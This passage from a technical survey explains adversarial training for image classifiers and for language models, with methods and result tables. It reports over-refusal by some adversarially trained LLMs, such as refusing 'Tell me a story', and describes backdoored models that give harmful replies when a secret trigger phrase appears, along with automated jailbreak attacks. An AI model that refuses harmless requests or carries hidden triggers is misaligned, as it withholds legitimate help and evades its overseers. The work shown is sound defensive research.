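Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods generalize poorly even in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of unchanged training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. The gap of 16 points compares with 6 points for ordinary training. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. They tested with ten-step PGD:

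| Dataset and training | Clean, without / with dropout | Robust, without / with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9% / 96.7% | 2.7% / 1.5% |
| SVHN, PGD | 91.7% / 93.1% | 54.2% / 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 3) | 91.9% / 94.1% | 54.4% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% / 93.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.5% / 85.2% | 43.5% / 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 3) | 85.6% / 86.4% | 46.6% / 49.0% |

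Adding dropout to TRADES raised both clean and robust accuracy on both datasets, so the networks without dropout had not reached the limit of any unavoidable trade-off. The gain was larger on SVHN, where the loss in clean accuracy fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the loss was still over 7 points. Each result comes from a single run, and ten-step PGD is a weak test of robustness.

Mądry and colleagues showed in their capacity experiments that larger networks also lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training. Weight averaging mainly improves robustness, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark it lowered the clean accuracy of PGD training by 3 points.

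Starting from a pretrained network doesn't by itself remove the trade-off. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took ViT-B, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. It reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% under 20-step PGD, both slightly below the 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues, though the architectures differ. Wang and colleagues also found that 5% of the parameters received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training, so they updated only about 5% of them and left the rest at their pretrained values. This made ViT-B more robust than updating all the parameters did, under all four attacks they used.

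They argue that these parameters are specifically responsible for robustness. Setting them to zero reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.5%. But clean accuracy also fell, to 29.8%, and a model can't resist attacks on images that it already misclassifies. The experiment shows that the parameters are important to the network as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that they have a special role in robustness.

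### Mixing two classifiers

Another approach leaves the robust network alone and combines it with an accurate one. Let h be the robust classifier's probabilities and g the accurate one's, and let the mixture give h a weight α and g a weight 1 − α. An attacker who controls g completely can shift the difference between two labels by at most 1 − α. The mixture therefore keeps the correct label if, throughout the perturbation set, h gives it a lead over every other label of more than

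(1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.6 the required lead is 0.67. On images where h is very confident, the mixture is as robust as h. On other images, g can correct mistakes that h makes on unchanged inputs, but an attacker can also exploit g. Mixing works well if h is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, including under attack.

Bai and colleagues use this property in *MixedNUTS* (2024). They transform the robust network's outputs to widen the difference in confidence before mixing, without any further training. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.9. The drawback is that mixing requires running two networks on every input.

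### The leaderboard and a predicted ceiling

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest results to that date. Its method takes an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. The table also includes the previous CIFAR-10 record, by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the 2023 result with generated images. Later models may have passed these figures.

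| Dataset and ε | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best CIFAR-10 models have about 6 points more clean accuracy and nearly 30 points more robust accuracy than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, so most of the early loss in accuracy was avoidable. The MeanSparse figures need some caution because the method removes small deviations and so has a zero gradient for them, which can cause gradient masking.

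In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks to estimate how far scaling could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They fitted formulas that predict this accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. The formulas showed that earlier record models had used computation inefficiently. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% as scaling continues.

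The prediction extends well beyond the 74% they reached, and it assumes that training methods stay similar. They also ran a small test with people, using attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that human accuracy under these attacks also levels off near 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer show their original class. For those images, the correct label changes within the perturbation set, and a classifier that kept the old label would count as robust but be wrong about what the image shows.

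## Search and sampling in language models

A large language model (LLM) replies to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts still produce harmful replies. In adversarial training, developers search for these failures and train the model to refuse in those cases too.

### Why the image method needs changes

PGD changes pixel values in small steps, which isn't possible with tokens because they are discrete. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 possible 20-token additions to a prompt. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for LLMs, searches these additions by testing replacement tokens. One such search takes 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 for ten steps of gradient ascent, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues,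 2024).

Text also has no natural counterpart to the ℓ∞ set, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* notes that attacks on text classifiers have to limit some proxy for the change a reader would notice.

An image classifier fails when a small change to the input alters a label that should have stayed the same. In LLM safety, by contrast, a harmful reply is a failure whatever prompt led to it, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The perturbed prompt therefore doesn't have to keep its meaning.

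### Perturbing the embeddings

An LLM converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. Xhonneux and colleagues search over these numbers for a perturbation δᵢ to add to the embedding of each token i in the prompt, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. For three models with 7 billion parameters, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average norm of the embeddings.

Each harmful prompt x in the training data comes with a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps that raise log p(ŷ | x + δ), the log probability of the harmful reply. Their method, CAT, then holds δ fixed and adjusts the model to lower a weighted sum of three terms:

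−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(v | u).

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. In the third term, u is an ordinary prompt and v is a helpful reply to it. Without the third term, a model can achieve a low loss by refusing everything, so CAT trains on seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. The second term can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues add a threshold to stop it from dominating training.

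A variant called CAPO does not need ordinary conversations. It divides the ratio p(y)/p(ŷ) under attack by the original model's ratio on the unperturbed prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of the result and 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so training aims to make the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's about 7.4 times its original value. Exceeding the target also raises the loss, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

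These are some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. Robustness is the share of 40 harmful requests on which the most successful of three automated attacks failed:

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.1 | 97.5% | 60% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.4 | 65% | 60% |
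| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.7 | 100% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.8 | 100% | 22.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 60.3% | 7.3 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 56.7% | 5.5 | 99% | 90% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.7 | 42.5% | 40% |

The benefit varies greatly between models. CAT made Zephyr much more robust, but on Phi-3-Mini it did not reduce the strongest attack's success rate and caused many needless refusals. CAPO's 100% result also depends on the choice of attacks, since a fourth attack succeeded on 17.5% of requests. For R2D2, the paper's text gives 60% robustness against the strongest attack, but its table gives 40%.

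R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr models but refuses more than half of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues trace the refusals to the training data, where most harmful requests are commands. The model learned to refuse commands in general, including "Tell me a story". MMLU scores usually don't reflect these refusals because researchers run the test without the chat format that users see. With the chat format, the original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

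The search for perturbations improves robustness. On Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, CAPO raised robustness against one attack by 52.5 points with ten search steps and by 62.5 with a single step. The same preference training without perturbations raised it by 2.5 points.

### From embeddings to real prompts

Robustness to perturbed embeddings does not by itself imply robustness to changes in real prompts. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens are nearly at right angles, they are about 1.4 embedding lengths apart, far more than an ε of 5% of that length. The perturbation set then contains very few word substitutions, so even finding the exact inner maximum would not guarantee robustness to rewording.

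Any protection against real prompts therefore has to come from generalization. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under a token-based attack. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would produce with only four models.

Results for text classifiers are weaker. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, PGD training on embeddings raised a film-review classifier's accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 20% to 27%. DDi, the method that averages gradients over several adversarial examples, appeared to reach 61%. Most of that gain disappeared after the researchers corrected the model's extreme confidence, which had masked the gradients.

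*MixAT* (2025) also finds that continuous methods give limited protection against varied attacks made of real tokens, and combines continuous and discrete perturbations during training. Continuous search, which takes less compute, is still in use. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same combination of PGD on embeddings, an adversarial loss and a utility loss.

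### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training moves the search further into the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. Later layers represent more abstract features, so the researchers hope a small change to the stream corresponds to a change in meaning.

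Split the model into f, which turns the prompt into activations, and g, which turns activations into a reply. With a loss L, the search and the update are

search: choose δ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

update: choose θ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

PGD finds perturbations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and applies them only at the prompt's token positions. To keep the model useful, Sheshadri and colleagues either alternate adversarial training with training on ordinary conversations or add a KL penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions. The KL penalty generally worked better.

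They combined the method with refusal training and embedding perturbations. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the last column gives robustness under the most successful of six attacks:

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 100% | 51.2% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 85.7% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 61.3% | 99.8% | 93.2% |

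Refusal training alone produced most of the robustness gain, with no measured downside. The perturbations added 7.5 points of robustness but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true robustness may be higher in every row, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

On Llama 2, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 93.6% with refusal training, but only to 96.2% with both kinds of perturbation. The standard errors over three runs were 1.6 to 3.5 points, so this difference could be due to chance. Training with both perturbations took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

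Latent perturbations can also reach failures whose trigger nobody knows, whereas a search over tokens would have to find the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them give harmful replies when a secret phrase appeared. They trained the models on prompts without the phrase and scored the replies with a separate model. For one backdoor, the score with the phrase present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training and to 2.7 when they added latent perturbations. Without the phrase, the score rose from 2.2 to 4.4 with preference training and to 4.3 with latent perturbations added.

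The models may still have the harmful ability. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge and then retrained them on two examples of it. The retraining restored an average of 75% of the lost performance when the forgetting used standard methods, and 60% when it used latent perturbations. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and results depended on the choice of layers and perturbation size.

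### Training on sampled prompts

Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error. A search can miss the worst perturbation of a training prompt, and the training prompts can fail to cover what people write, which even a perfect search around those prompts would not fix. They argue that earlier work reduced the first error and neglected the second, which leaves models vulnerable to ordinary rewordings.

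Their method, DAT, samples new prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary LLM learns the probability of a reply given a prompt, while this model learns prompts and replies jointly. One can therefore fix a harmful reply and sample prompts likely to precede it. Training goes as follows:

1. For each harmful reply in the data, sample 1,000 prompts.
2. Run them on the model to be trained and keep the 16 that most effectively produce harmful replies.
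3. Perturb the embeddings of these prompts by gradient ascent, as in CAT.
4. Update the model to prefer a refusal, with a KL penalty on ordinary prompts.

Sampling chooses the starting points, and gradient ascent searches around them. Hu and colleagues put no limit on the size of the perturbation (ε = ∞) and limit the attack only by its number of steps. Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited embedding attacks break every model they tested, so the true inner maximum is useless as a training target without a size limit, and DAT trains against the attacks that a short search can reach.

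Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss averaged over sampled prompts differs from the average over real ones by at most 2Mτ, where M bounds the size of the loss and τ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of sampled and real prompts for a given reply. This distance ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. At τ = 1 the bound adds no information, since two losses between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M. Nobody has measured τ for real prompts. The proof also assumes unfiltered samples, but the method keeps only the most damaging 1.6%, so it is closer to CVaR training than to averaging over real prompts.

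They tested DAT on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and reported substantially greater robustness than with earlier methods. They gave CAT the same number of updates and tuned the settings on CAT, so neither choice favours DAT.

### Training on sampled replies

Sampling from the model can also find bad replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward model scores them, and training lowers the probability of those with low scores. A failure with probability one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples, so training is unlikely to correct it directly.

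Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, add a second set of samples. If p(s) is the model's probability of reply s and r(s) its reward, they aim to draw replies with weight proportional to

p(s) · exp(−βr(s)),

and then lower their probability. This is a Gibbs distribution with −r as the loss and temperature 1/β. A second language model learns to generate such replies, and importance weights correct for its errors. Zhao and colleagues train this second model to cover many kinds of bad reply, since one that always produced the same failure would leave the others untouched.

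If the samples are exact, the added step follows the gradient of log E[exp(−βr)], which is β times the soft maximum of −r. The method therefore lowers a mixture of the average and the soft maximum, and does not search for the single worst reply.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that completes one prompt with two tokens, so that they can calculate the total probability of bad replies exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their method kept lowering it and reached a much smaller final value, with nearly the same average reward and half as many updates to the model.

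### What each approach reaches

A search over tokens can find strange prompts that a sampler would almost never produce. Hu and colleagues call these prompts model-specific because they exploit one model's quirks and usually fail on others. Sampled prompts work on other models more often, which suggests that they reflect weaknesses common to models trained on similar data. A sampler can also cover many phrasings that a local search never visits.

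Embedding and latent searches can reach internal states that no known prompt produces. This is useful against hidden triggers, but some of the training may go into states that no prompt could produce. Sampled replies show failures that occur on the training prompts, but not those that only a different prompt would cause.

### Estimating how often a failure occurs

A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Measuring frequency requires a distribution over inputs, and plain sampling needs about a billion prompts to see one event with probability 10⁻⁹.

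In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compare less compute-intensive methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They define eight distributions over prompts, such as random English words, and estimate how often a particular token is the model's top prediction. To get the true values, they run 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, and choose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and distribution. They limit each method to 65,536 model calls.

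Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the event more likely, and weights each prompt that produces the event by p/q, where p is the prompt's original probability. If the event has probability 10⁻⁸ under p and 10% under q, these weights average 10⁻⁷, so the estimate averages 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, the true probability. One version uses gradients to reweight the tokens at each position separately. The other samples whole prompts with probability proportional to p · exp(M/T), where M is the target token's logit. This is again a Gibbs distribution, and it can be sampled with a random walk that accepts or rejects each proposed step.

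Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event without finding an example of it. It splits each random prompt's final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

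Wu and Hilton score an estimate q̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/q̂ − log(p/q̂) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by activation extrapolation. Reweighting token positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which helped every method but would not be available in a real application.

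"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" points out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it involves finding bad inputs and training on them. Training to lower an extrapolated estimate would be a new method. In the extreme case, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

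*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no example and returns zero, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability. It also describes splitting a rare event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Nine stages, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, would give 10⁻⁹, and each stage would be common enough to sample.

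### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. Even if this probability is only one in a million for each query, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, at n = 10,000 and about 1.7% at n = 100,000.

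They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data.

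Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific reply, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful replies. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword, the forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if users adapt their prompts to the model.

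To cover such changes, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability under a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that might occur. If every possible prompt has probability at least w, and a deterministic model's total failure probability is below w, then no prompt makes it fail. For prompts of 20 freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, w is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴, while the smallest probabilities in their experiments were about 10⁻⁹.
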